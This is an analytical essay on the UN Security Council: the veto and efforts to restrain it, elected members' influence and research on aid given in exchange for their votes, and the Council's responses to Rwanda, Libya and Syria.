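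The Council designed its 2015 sanctions relief for Iran so that a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. When it lifted its sanctions under that year's nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return 30 days after a complaint from a party to the deal, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025.

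The snapback formally took effect, but Russia and China deny that it was valid and say the sanctions ended for good that October. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), they also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel, and the sanctions committee still had no chair more than nine months into 2026. The draft they vetoed in September had 11 votes in favour. Clever drafting can remove one chance to veto, but permanent members have other ways to obstruct.

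### The hidden veto

Governments often drop or weaken a draft because they expect a veto. Diplomats call this the hidden or pocket veto. It leaves little trace, because a draft normally becomes an official document only once its sponsors think it can pass. In 1999, for example, NATO members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto military action against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, so NATO bombed without asking the Council for authority, and the veto totals don't include the case.

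The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds First-Ever Debate on Historic Veto Resolution* reports that at the 2023 debate, Ireland's delegate drew on his country's recent term on the Council to describe the chilling effect of veto threats. Security Council Report wants an independent institute to record such threats, along with who made them and what the draft contained. That would help, but implied threats are easy to deny, and a sponsor can blame a veto for a draft that was going to fail anyway.

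Veto totals can therefore mislead in either direction. A year with few vetoes may mean that the five agreed or that other members abandoned their drafts early, while a year with many may mean that sponsors have started forcing votes they know they will lose. Sievers and Daws think sponsors have been doing this since 2000, and especially since 2010, because some members are less willing to keep the Council's divisions out of public view.

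### Uniting for Peace

The Assembly created the Uniting for Peace procedure in November 1950. That summer the Council had been able to back South Korea against the North's invasion only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. He returned in August and began to use his veto, so the United States turned to the Assembly.

Under resolution 377, if disagreement among the five stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including armed force. Either nine members of the Council or a majority of the Assembly can call the session, and the Assembly's recommendations need two-thirds of the votes cast. The Council has referred matters to the Assembly eight times, but never between 1982 and 2022, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure five times.

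The Assembly has used the procedure to recommend force only once, in Korea in 1951, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Assembly was only endorsing what the Council had already approved. The procedure's best result came in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions about the attack on Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and both countries had withdrawn by the end of December. American financial pressure probably contributed more to the withdrawal than the vote did.

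No comparable pressure has moved Russia in Ukraine. The Assembly has provided a measure of world opinion and a legal record, which are useful but do not stop an army. It also does not need resolution 377 to provide them. The lawyer Larry Johnson, cited by Security Council Report, points out that the Assembly now meets all year and routinely discusses matters that are before the Council. In 2016 it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without invoking the resolution.

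### The duty to abstain

The UN Charter requires Security Council members to abstain from Chapter VI votes on disputes to which they are parties. Members did so eight times between 1946 and 1951, and three of those abstentions were Britain's. The legal scholar Enrico Milano found 16 breaches of the rule between 1952 and 1990. Argentina cited it in 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory, but hardly any member has followed it since.

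When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in March 2014, no Council member mentioned the duty to abstain. The other four permanent members may have worried that it would be used against them next. In February 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". If Russia had done so, that month's draft would have passed with its eleven votes.

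The exemption for Chapter VII makes the rule less useful than this suggests. The more a draft reads like an order, the more easily Russia can claim that it falls under Chapter VII and that Russia may therefore veto it. A draft that plainly belongs under Chapter VI will usually only urge and recommend.

The word "party" is just as hard to define. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the war in Sudan that the other fourteen members supported. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *The Judge Who Armed the War*, argues that Russia was a party because it was involved in the war. She also argues that the draft fell under Chapter VI, because it only urged the two sides to stop fighting and recommended mediation. In support, she cites Russia's complaint that the draft bypassed Sudan's government, since that objection makes sense only if Sudan's consent was necessary, as it is outside Chapter VII.

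Her reading of the draft is persuasive, but Russia's complaint is weaker evidence for it than she suggests. Russia could also make a political objection to a Chapter VII measure on grounds of sovereignty. And if supporting one side makes a state a party, the United States would have to abstain on many drafts about Gaza, because it arms Israel. That may well be fair, but it gives the United States, like Russia, a strong reason to resist the definition.

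According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026), Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution in March 2026 that would define "party to a dispute". In June, Liechtenstein (2026) said at the reform talks that it wanted all states to apply the rule fully and consistently, and agreed with Egypt that this could not replace Council reform. An Assembly definition would not bind the Council, but it would make it harder for a member to claim that the rule's meaning is unclear.

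### Two pledges on mass atrocities

In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed that the permanent five should not veto military intervention to protect civilians unless their "vital state interests" were at stake, an exception that would have covered most cases that matter. At the 2005 World Summit, leaders accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes but did not mention the veto, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States. In 2012 five small states proposed a General Assembly text on restraining the veto. They withdrew it after the permanent five opposed it and the UN's top lawyer advised that it would need the support of two-thirds of all members.

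Supporters then turned to voluntary promises, and launched two in 2015.

| | French–Mexican declaration | Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | The permanent five, collectively | Any state, as a present or future Council member |
| What it covers | No veto in cases of mass atrocity | No vote against a "credible" draft to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes |
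| States in support | 107 | 130, plus two observers |
| Permanent members in support | France | France and the United Kingdom |

Britain's support for the Code depended on the word "credible", perhaps because it feared that a sponsor might present a political attack as an attempt to protect civilians. Neither text says who decides whether a draft is credible or an atrocity is under way. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could raise a case, on his own initiative or at the request of fifty states.

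France and Britain last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama. They had not used it for a quarter of a century when they promised to limit their use of it. China, Russia and the United States, which cast all the recent vetoes, have made no such promise. The number of supporters still shows what most governments think, and it could embarrass a French or British government that considered using the veto again.

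Some lawyers argue that international law already forbids a veto that shields genocide. In September 2025 Slovenia's president urged the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether it does. Sceptics reply that leaders at the 2005 World Summit worded their text carefully to avoid creating a legal duty to act.

### A debate after every veto

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 by consensus on 26 April 2022. It requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same subject, and it does not depend on a promise from the five. The member that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain itself, though every one so far has chosen to speak. Liechtenstein led the effort, with the stated aim of making vetoes more politically damaging to the members that cast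 them, according to PassBlue's *Liechtenstein’s ‘Veto Initiative’ Wins Wide Approval at the UN* (2022).

France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. Two months after the invasion of Ukraine, the resolution looked like a way to put pressure on Russia. It also placed little burden on the three of them, because France and Britain were not using the veto and the Assembly was already discussing most of the subjects on which the United States used it.

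The Assembly had held 13 such debates by the end of 2025. The one on Iran took place on 1 October 2026, the tenth working day after the veto. China blamed the United States for leaving the nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, while the European Union defended the expert panel. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the debates "cannot substitute" for action by the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

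Permanent members have certainly not stopped. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 58 draft resolutions vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, 17 of them after resolution 76/262. Combining this with Security Council Report's figures for 2015 to 2024 gives a rough comparison:

| Period | Drafts vetoed | Per year |
|---|---|---|
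| January 2000 to April 2022 | 41 | 1.8 |
| The last part of that, from January 2015 | about 21 | about 3 |
| April 2022 to September 2025 | 17 | 5.0 |

The veto rate depends heavily on events that no Assembly debate could have prevented, so it does not show that the resolution failed or made things worse. Eight of the 17 vetoed drafts were about the war in Gaza. Without them the rate is 2.6 a year, slightly below that of the preceding seven years. That comparison is also unfair, because it removes a war from only one of the two periods, and Syria accounts for many of the earlier vetoes.

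The resolution may also have changed which drafts reach a vote. A sponsor that expects a veto now has a reason to go ahead, because the veto will lead to a public debate. Russia told the Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" and a wish to make an opponent look bad. Russia has an interest in saying this, but it could be partly true, and it would raise the number of vetoes. If the debates have deterred some vetoes, nobody can count them. And because the rule applied to all five permanent members from the same day, there is no exempt member to compare them with.

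The figures since then do not settle whether the debates restrain the veto. UAE Mission to the UN (2026) welcomed the drop in vetoes in 2025, but at least three more drafts were vetoed between April and October 2026. There is some evidence that a debate alone does little to deter a determined government. In 2023 the American delegate told the Assembly that his country would refrain from using the veto except in "rare, extraordinary circumstances", but the United States cast eight vetoes between October 2023 and September 2025.

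### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the veto mainly argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN and prevents the Council from authorizing a war against one of them. Ukraine best illustrates the second argument. In 2022, eleven members voted to order Russia out of Ukraine. If eleven votes had also been enough to authorize force, the Council could have called for a war against a state with thousands of nuclear weapons. Most governments would surely have hesitated, but because of the veto, nobody had to rely on their restraint.

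The claim justifies a much narrower veto than the one that exists. The February draft did not authorize force, and Evatt's 1945 complaint about a veto on a "talking match" applies to it. Most of the recent vetoes did not protect a great power from attack. By Sievers and Daws's count, the United States has vetoed 17 drafts on the Middle East and the Palestinian question since 2000, and Russia has vetoed 18 on Syria. Together these make up about three-fifths of the drafts vetoed in that period, and nearly all of these vetoes protected an ally.

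A defender can answer that a great power might also leave an organization that kept ordering its allies about. The Korean War is mixed evidence for this. When the Council backed a war against a Soviet ally in 1950, the Soviet Union stayed in the UN and returned to its Council seat, but it still had a veto there.

Russia has also argued that the veto forces members to compromise. The American abstention on Gaza in March 2024 suggests that it can, if the permanent member wants some kind of resolution. But when that member wants no resolution, or only an empty one, the others have nothing to bargain with.

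The first claim, that the veto keeps great powers in the UN, is hard to test there because all five have always had one. The Council of Europe, where Russia had no veto, offers a comparison. Within three weeks of the invasion, Russia had announced that it was leaving and the other members had expelled it. It therefore had no say when they set up the register of damage the following year. Russia kept its seat on the Security Council, whose other members still have to deal with its ambassador every time they want a resolution on the war.

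## The ten elected seats: influence, aid and the Gaza resolution of 2024

The ten elected members together hold less than 2% of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, yet governments campaign for years to win a seat. Either a temporary seat gives its holder power that the index doesn't measure, or it mainly makes the five permanent members' privileges easier for the other 188 states to accept. The Gaza ceasefire resolution of March 2024 is a good test because the elected members wrote it, and the United States disliked it and could have vetoed it.

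### Resolution 2728

Before that month's ceasefire vote, the Council had voted nine times on drafts about the war and adopted two, neither of which called for a ceasefire, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2024). The United States, which wanted any ceasefire tied to the release of the hostages, had vetoed three of the drafts.

The elected members in 2024 were Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, South Korea and Switzerland. Mozambique coordinated the group in March and showed the whole Council a draft resolution on the 18th. The draft demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan, leading to a "permanent sustainable ceasefire", and, in a separate paragraph, the unconditional release of all hostages.

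The ten disagreed. A minority expected another American veto if the two demands were not linked, and saw no point in going ahead. Others wanted a clear call for a ceasefire and were ready to accept a veto. On 21 March Mozambique put the draft under "silence procedure", in which a text stands as agreed unless a member objects by a set hour. Britain and the United States objected. Only seven of the ten co-sponsored the draft, which they put forward for a vote unchanged.

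The next day Russia and China vetoed a rival American draft that tied the ceasefire to the hostage talks. Negotiators then returned to the elected members' text and reached a compromise by merging the two paragraphs into one. This let the American delegation read the ceasefire and hostage demands as linked, while Algeria could read them as separate. All ten elected members co-sponsored this version. About an hour before the meeting on 25 March, the sponsors replaced "permanent" with "lasting" at the Americans' request.

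Russia proposed restoring the word "permanent" to the text. *Security Council Demands Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza for Month of Ramadan* (United Nations, 2024) records that only Algeria, China and Russia voted for this, while the United States voted against and the other eleven members abstained. Nine of the ten sponsors therefore did not support a word from their own draft, presumably because restoring it would have caused the resolution to fail. The Council then adopted the text by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

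South Korea's delegate called the 2024 Gaza resolution the first adopted text on a regional subject that elected members had introduced. That can only be true of the ten acting together, since Malta and the United Arab Emirates had drafted the two earlier Gaza resolutions as elected members. It was still an achievement, because the ten chose the subject and the main demand, and kept pressing for a text even after the great powers had just defeated each other's drafts. But they got the American abstention by letting the United States edit the key paragraph.

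#### Whether it bound anyone

The American delegate called the resolution "non-binding", although Africanews' *Gaza war UN Security Council passes first resolution calling for a ceasefire* (2024) describes Council resolutions as legally binding. South Korea took a middle position, saying the text was "not explicitly coercive under Chapter VII" but expressed a consensus that both sides had to respect. Even Yemen, which supported the resolution on behalf of the Arab states, called it a first step towards a binding one.

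The American position looks legally weak. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that the duty to carry out Council decisions is not confined to Chapter VII and that the wording of each text matters. The Gaza resolution uses the word "demands", which is strong. In practice the argument made little difference, because any measure to enforce the resolution would have needed American consent.

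When Ramadan ended about two weeks later, Israel had not stopped fighting and Hamas had not released the hostages. The abstention did annoy Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who cancelled a delegation's visit to Washington. In May Israeli ground forces entered Rafah, which Switzerland had told the Council must not happen. In June the Council adopted an American draft backing a three-stage ceasefire deal. In November the elected ten proposed another draft, which included the words "unconditional" and "permanent", and the United States vetoed it.

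### What elected members can do

An elected member holds the Council's presidency for a month at least once, and often twice, during its term. The president arranges the programme of work and can hold a debate on a subject of its choice. The Council on Foreign Relations says this gives elected members some influence over the agenda, though the presidency gives them no influence over the outcome.

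The sanctions committees may matter more. For each set of sanctions, the Council normally creates a committee to decide who goes on the list and who gets an exemption. All fifteen members belong to it, and it works by consensus, so Guyana can hold up a name just as the United States can. Elected members also chair most of these committees, and a determined chair can have influence, as Canada's ambassador Robert Fowler did on the Angola committee. In 2000 the committee received a report by outside experts that named two sitting African presidents as helping the rebels evade sanctions. Governments had known about much of this for years without saying so publicly.

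Elected members can also write resolutions together. Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics* credits them with much of the Council's renewed energy in 2014. That year Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg drafted the resolution that let UN aid convoys enter Syria without its government's consent, and all fifteen members voted for it. Like the Gaza resolution, it could pass only if no permanent member vetoed it.

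#### The blocking vote

Some diplomats call the power of any seven members to block a resolution the "sixth veto". The elected members can use it even when all five permanent members want a resolution, but only if seven of the ten refuse to support it.

The elected members seldom include a ready-made group of seven, the number needed to block a text that all the permanent members support. The Non-Aligned Movement is the most likely candidate, but it had only five full members on the Council in 2022, one fewer than the year before, according to Sievers and Daws in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*.

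Elected members can block a draft more easily when the five permanent members are divided. If China and Russia abstain, five elected members are enough, because only eight possible votes remain. By Security Council Report's count, four drafts failed for lack of votes in 2018 and three were vetoed. Of the four that lacked votes, three were Russian texts on Syria and one was an American text on Gaza that only the United States voted for. Other permanent members also withheld their votes from these drafts, so the elected members did not defeat them alone. But a permanent member cannot pass a text by itself and has to find most of its missing votes among the elected ten.

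### Short terms and the penholder

The General Assembly now elects new members in June, and they take their seats in January. They leave two years later, just as their diplomats have learned the files. They cannot stand for immediate re-election, so they have no next term in which to call in a favour or carry out a threat. The permanent members' delegations have kept records since 1946 and know that they will still be on the Council after the elected members leave.

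Regional groups settle many elections in advance by putting forward only as many candidates as there are seats. African states mostly take turns, while the largest Latin American states have served far more often than their neighbours. Brazil and Japan each spent 16 years on the Council between 1946 and 2001, Argentina 14 and India 12. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, found that only population reliably predicted a country's election. Wealth, American aid and closeness to the United States had little or no effect.

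The elected members' other handicap is that France, Britain and the United States are the penholders on most subjects, meaning that they draft the Council's resolutions on them. The Council's rules of procedure do not mention the role, which developed informally over the past two decades. France has long drafted the texts on Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Britain those on Libya and Yemen, and the United States those on South Sudan and Western Sahara. China and Russia are rarely penholders.

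Suppose the mandate of a peacekeeping mission in Africa expires on 30 June. The penholder writes a draft in early June and shows it to the other permanent members. The elected members, perhaps including the mission's neighbours, receive it in the third week of the month. They can ask for changes, but the text already reflects a bargain among the five, and any member that holds out risks ending the mission. No rule prevents an elected member from circulating its own draft, and this worked for the Gaza resolution, but it is much harder when a deadline is near and the five have already agreed.

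### What a seat is worth in aid

Nobody would pay for elected members' votes if those members had no influence, so economists have tested for influence by measuring whether countries receive more money while they are on the Council.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied American aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001, and UN aid from 1960. Their American sample has 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year. In a plain comparison, members received more than four times as much American aid as non-members. Because the states that win seats may attract more aid anyway, Kuziemko and Werker also compared each country with itself in other years, after allowing for worldwide and regional trends. Countries received 59% more American aid and 8% more UN aid in the years they held a seat. For a typical developing country,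 this came to about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

Neither figure is firm, though readers often quote both as if they were. The American one is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if a seat had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large up to one time in ten. The UN figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

Kuziemko and Werker found a stronger result when they sorted years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received no extra American aid in the quietest years, but in the busiest they received almost 170% more, or about $45 million, and 53% more UN aid. Among the five largest UN aid agencies, only UNICEF, which Americans had led since 1947, showed a clear increase in busy years, of 63%.

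#### Why fixed terms help

Suppose Zambia's aid rises while it sits on the Council. If its diplomats had been gaining influence generally, and that won Zambia both the seat and the money, aid should start to rise before the election. If the seat drew donors' attention to Zambia's poverty, aid should stay high after the term ends. If donors are paying for Zambia's vote, aid should rise around the election and fall when the term ends.

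The fixed term makes this last comparison fairly reliable. Zambia leaves after two years regardless of how well its economy or its diplomats have done. It also cannot time its membership to coincide with a war, because countries start campaigning for seats years ahead. The table converts Kuziemko and Werker's estimates into percentages, relative to the same country's aid in other years.

| Year | American aid | UN aid |
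|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after | +16% | +4% |

Only the second-year American figure is statistically strong, but the overall pattern is what we would expect if aid were payment for votes. UN aid lags a little, probably because the UN figures record money paid out while the American ones record money promised.

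Nobody can run this test on the permanent five, because they do not rotate off the Council.

#### A weakness in the estimate

The method uses the logarithm of aid, and zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker counted countries that received nothing as receiving one dollar. If a country goes from nothing to $1 million, its aid then appears to have grown a millionfold, which can greatly raise the average.

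In their appendix, the gain in busy years fell from about 170% to about 40% when they left out the years in which a country got no American aid. In quiet years, members received about 41% less than usual, a statistically strong result. It is hard to see why the United States would penalize a country for sitting on a quiet Council, and the paper does not discuss it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith offer a partial explanation for the gap between the two busy-year estimates. They found that much of the increase went to countries that had not been receiving American aid before, while existing recipients gained only modestly.

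So the direction of the effect in busy years is fairly certain, but its size is not. Kuziemko and Werker note that two other economists, Tamura and Kunieda, reached the same conclusion with different specifications.

### Loans, and how members voted

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lend money on terms that their member governments oversee, and the United States has the largest share of the votes in both. In two 2009 papers, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland examined whether the two lenders treated Council members better. They found that among 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. Among 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, Council members were more likely to be in an IMF lending programme. Those programmes also tended to have fewer conditions, which the political science site Good Authority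 also reports.

These studies covered who sat on the Council but not how they voted. Dreher, Lang, Vreeland and colleagues (2021) later collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015 for *Bilateral or Multilateral?*. Members that voted with the United States received more American aid and larger IMF and World Bank loans than other countries, while members that voted against it did not.

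Governments friendly to the United States got American aid directly, while politically distant ones got loans through the IMF and the World Bank. Dreher and colleagues think presidents use the international lenders to hide payments that voters or Congress would dislike. When Tanzania joined the Council in 1975, American aid to it rose from $38 million to $116 million. American aid to Bangladesh fell in 1979, when the country was moving away from the American position in the General Assembly, but new IMF lending to it rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next.

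Favours can take other forms too. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2010), in *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*, used Council membership to measure how much an ally mattered to the United States during the Cold War. They concluded that an ally's strategic value led the State Department to under-report its human rights abuses and six national newspapers to cover them less.

### Growth and democracy

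Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, found that elected members did worse than comparable states despite the extra aid. The members' economies grew, but more slowly, and the 3.5% "contraction" the paper describes is relative to other countries. In the working paper, income per head grew by an average of 5.2% for members and 8.7% for other countries over the two years of the term and the two years after it.

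They then matched each member with the four countries most like it in population, income and level of democracy. The next table gives the differences over four years.

| Members compared with similar non-members | All | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per head, percentage points | −2.5 | +0.7 | −5.0 |
| Democracy score, from 0 to 1 | −0.020 | +0.021 | −0.055 |
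| Restrictions on the press, from 0 to 100 | +2.6 | −0.2 | +5.8 |

The differences are all statistically significant for non-democracies, but none are for democracies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain this by arguing that an autocrat who can pay his supporters with unconditional foreign aid has less need of a productive economy to tax and less reason to tolerate critics. An elected leader has to satisfy too many people for this to work.

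The matched growth gap after two years is only 0.4 points and could easily be chance, so most of the damage appears after the country has left the Council. Bad policy may take time to slow an economy, but the delay also leaves more time for other causes to affect growth.

A more serious problem is that countries where democracy had recently declined were more likely to win seats. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith trace this to eleven cases, most of them African, and call it a coincidence, since African states take turns. They may be right, but a coincidence in the sample can distort the results as much as a real cause can, particularly the results on democracy.

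Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, tested whether aid does the damage by looking only at members whose aid did not rise. These countries had the same poor outcomes, again worse in non-democracies. Bashir and Lim suggest that governments may instead behave worse on the Council because they fear international punishment less, or that the countries that win seats may differ from the others in some unmeasured way.

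Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) reply in *Aid* that aid is only one form of "easy money", and that loans can serve as a substitute bribe. This is a fair answer to the narrow point, and it fits the findings on the IMF and the World Bank. But it also makes their theory harder to test, because a country that received neither aid nor loans might have received something else. The link between a seat and slow growth in autocracies may well be real, but the evidence that aid causes it is weak.

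### Bought votes or useful friends

The aid results could also arise without vote-buying, if donors give more to countries that matter to them for other reasons and those countries happen to be on the Council and vote with the United States. Dreher and colleagues cite Jordan, which served in 2014 and 2015, as an example of a friendly country that got more direct aid. But Jordan was also taking in large numbers of refugees from Syria, so the United States had good reason to help it with or without a vote.

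This reading explains single cases better than the whole pattern. Jordan would still have mattered in 2016, but on average the extra aid fades once a country's term ends. The effect also doesn't come only from the Gulf War, when the United States was seeking votes and allies at once. When Kuziemko and Werker excluded 1990 and 1991, the gain in busy years was still about 130%, though the estimate was less certain. There is also direct evidence of punishment. The United States cut aid to Yemen after it voted in November 1990 against authorizing force to free Kuwait.

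The aid is therefore better explained as payment tied to votes, though Kuziemko and Werker's word "bribery" may be too strong. They admit that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. Sponsors also adjust their drafts to win support, so a member may vote with the United States because the United States has already made concessions on the text. Some of the aid probably rewards votes that the member would have cast anyway.

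Dreher and colleagues argue that the United States pays elected members because it wants unanimity, even though four elected votes are enough when the five permanent members agree. They cite Christoph Mikulaschek's finding that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. On this view, an elected member's support is worth paying for even when its vote cannot change the result, because that support makes the decision look like the world's and not just the great powers'.

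The Shapley–Shubik index cannot measure that kind of power, but a government can easily use it for its own benefit instead of for the region that elected it. It also weakens the blocking vote, because seven elected members must all refuse to support a resolution to stop it when the other eight are in favour, and a permanent member with money to offer needs to win over only one of the seven.

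## Rwanda, Libya and Syria: which crises the Council acts on

An elected member's vote is worth money only in a crisis that the Council takes up, and many wars never reach its agenda. Lundgren and Klamberg (2022) found in *Selective Attention* that 84 countries had an armed conflict on their territory between 1989 and 2019, and that the Council formally discussed 43 of them. It formally discussed Sudan 244 times but never the civil war in Sri Lanka, which was as long and as deadly.

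The veto is one reason the Council fails to act in some crises, and the one people often blame. Governments also stay out because they have little at stake, because they would have to spend money and risk soldiers' lives, or because they distrust whoever would intervene. Abolishing the veto would not help a country to which nobody wants to send troops. The mix of reasons was different in Rwanda, Libya and Syria.

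### Rwanda, 1994

In October 1993 the Council created UNAMIR, a mission of about 2,500 soldiers, to help carry out a peace agreement between Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army. In January 1994 the mission's Canadian commander, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York that an informant had told him of hidden weapons and of orders to register the capital's Tutsi, probably to kill them. UN headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons.

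On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane, and within hours soldiers and militias began killing moderate Hutu politicians and Tutsi. The next day soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, the best unit in the UN mission, and urged other governments to withdraw theirs. When Belgian troops abandoned a school in Kigali on 11 April, militias killed most of the roughly 2,000 people sheltering there.

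Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali gave the Council three options on 20 April: a large reinforcement authorized to use force, a cut to about 270 people, or complete withdrawal. The next day the Council unanimously chose the cut. Rwanda, which had begun an elected term in January, also voted. Its ambassador represented the government whose army was taking part in the genocide.

The United States had at first wanted to withdraw the whole mission from Rwanda. Eighteen of its soldiers had died in one battle in Somalia the previous October, it paid almost a third of the UN's peacekeeping bill, and President Clinton was about to sign a directive restricting American support for new missions. Britain and the United States also resisted using the word "genocide", which might have implied a duty to act. The Council's statement of 30 April therefore described the crime in the language of the Genocide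 Convention but did not call it genocide.

On 17 May the Council changed its mind and authorized 5,500 troops. Several African governments offered soldiers but had no vehicles or equipment for them, and richer governments were slow to lend any. The mission had 550 troops by 25 July, according to the UN's 1999 independent inquiry. By then the Patriotic Front had won the war and ended the genocide, in which about 800,000 people died.

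France did move quickly. In June the Council voted to let it lead a force into the south-west of the country, with ten members in favour and five abstaining. Some of the reluctance came from distrust of France, which had armed and trained the Rwandan army. French troops saved thousands of Tutsi, but members of the defeated government also escaped to Zaire through the zone the French controlled.

A permanent member could have vetoed a reinforcement in Rwanda in April, and the other members knew it, but removing the veto would not have produced any soldiers. The Charter's drafters expected governments to place forces at the Council's disposal under Article 43, but none ever agreed to do so (Chesterman 2025, *Untied Nations?*). The Council can therefore authorize force only when some state is already willing to lead. The main causes of failure in Rwanda were cost and a lack of interest.

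Experts disagree about how much a willing Council could have done. Dallaire believed that about 5,000 well-equipped troops could have stopped most of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated in 2000 that even a large American intervention would have saved only about 125,000 more people, because the killing went so fast and Washington would have needed about two weeks to recognize it as genocide. His timetable is plausible for troops sent from the United States, but it does not excuse the April vote, because UNAMIR was already in Rwanda, protecting people in a stadium, a hotel and a hospital.

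### Libya, 2011

The Council authorized force in Libya about a month after the first protests against Muammar Gaddafi. On 26 February 2011 it unanimously imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of his family and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. On 12 March the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. By then Gaddafi's army was advancing on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he was promising to show them no mercy.

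Resolution 1973 passed on 17 March with ten votes for and none against, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. It allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation force. The African Union had rejected military intervention a week earlier, but Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa all voted for the resolution. If two of them had abstained, it would have failed even without a veto.

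Libya met nearly all the conditions for action that Rwanda had lacked. France and Britain wanted to act and had aircraft within reach. The ban on occupation limited the commitment required. Gaddafi had quarrelled with most Arab governments, so no permanent member had a strong reason to protect him, and China said that the Arab League's request had influenced its position.

The dispute began with the bombing. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that NATO should continue its operations as long as Gaddafi held power. NATO aircraft supported the rebels until October, when the aircraft hit his convoy outside Sirte and fighters on the ground killed him. Chesterman says some states welcomed the fall of a murderous dictator, while others saw regime change presented as humanitarian action.

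NATO's defenders argue that Gaddafi's army endangered civilians as long as it could fight, so the only way to protect them was to defeat it. That may have been true around Benghazi in March, but the argument is much harder to apply to Sirte, where NATO was helping rebels besiege a town that largely supported Gaddafi. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the government had not verified the threat to civilians and that a limited operation had drifted into regime change.

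Once Russia and China had abstained, they could do little about the operation in Libya. The resolution had no expiry date, and ending the authorization would have required a new resolution, which the three permanent members using it could veto. Lawyers call this the reverse veto. The Council ended the operation only after Gaddafi's death, when nobody objected.

### Syria, from 2011

The Syrian government began shooting protesters in March 2011, the same month the bombing of Libya started. In October, France, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom proposed a draft resolution that condemned the repression and hinted at sanctions. It received nine votes in favor, but Russia and China vetoed it. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. The Russian ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

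South Africa's abstention suggests that the distrust was genuine and not just a pretext. The country had voted for the Libya resolution and had no alliance with Syria, but it now complained that states had abused the Council's texts and gone far beyond their mandates.

In February 2012 the Council voted on another draft, which supported an Arab League plan for a political transition and stated expressly that it did not authorize force. This time India and South Africa voted in favor, as did every other member except Russia and China, which again used their vetoes. The explicit limit persuaded states that had worried about a second Libya, but not Russia or China. Russia could still object that the Arab plan amounted to removing President Bashar al-Assad by other means, but that is an objection to losing an ally rather than to being misled.

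Russia had other reasons to protect Assad. It sold him weapons and used a naval facility on the Syrian coast, and from September 2015 it bombed his opponents. Russia and China had also jointly vetoed drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before they had a grievance over Libya. So the Libya intervention probably made the Syrian vetoes easier to defend and lost the Western powers some support among other states, but it is unlikely to have decided Russia's vote.

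The vetoes blocked sanctions and, in May 2014, a referral to the International Criminal Court that thirteen members supported. They may not have prevented a military rescue, because few governments were offering one. After a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the British House of Commons voted against joining air strikes by 285 to 272, and President Obama asked Congress for approval that he never got.

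Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons, and the Council endorsed the plan unanimously. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria had not declared its whole stockpile. When investigators blamed it for a sarin attack in 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The UN's human rights office later estimated that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years.

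| Possible cause | Rwanda | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | None cast | None cast | Blocked sanctions and a criminal referral |
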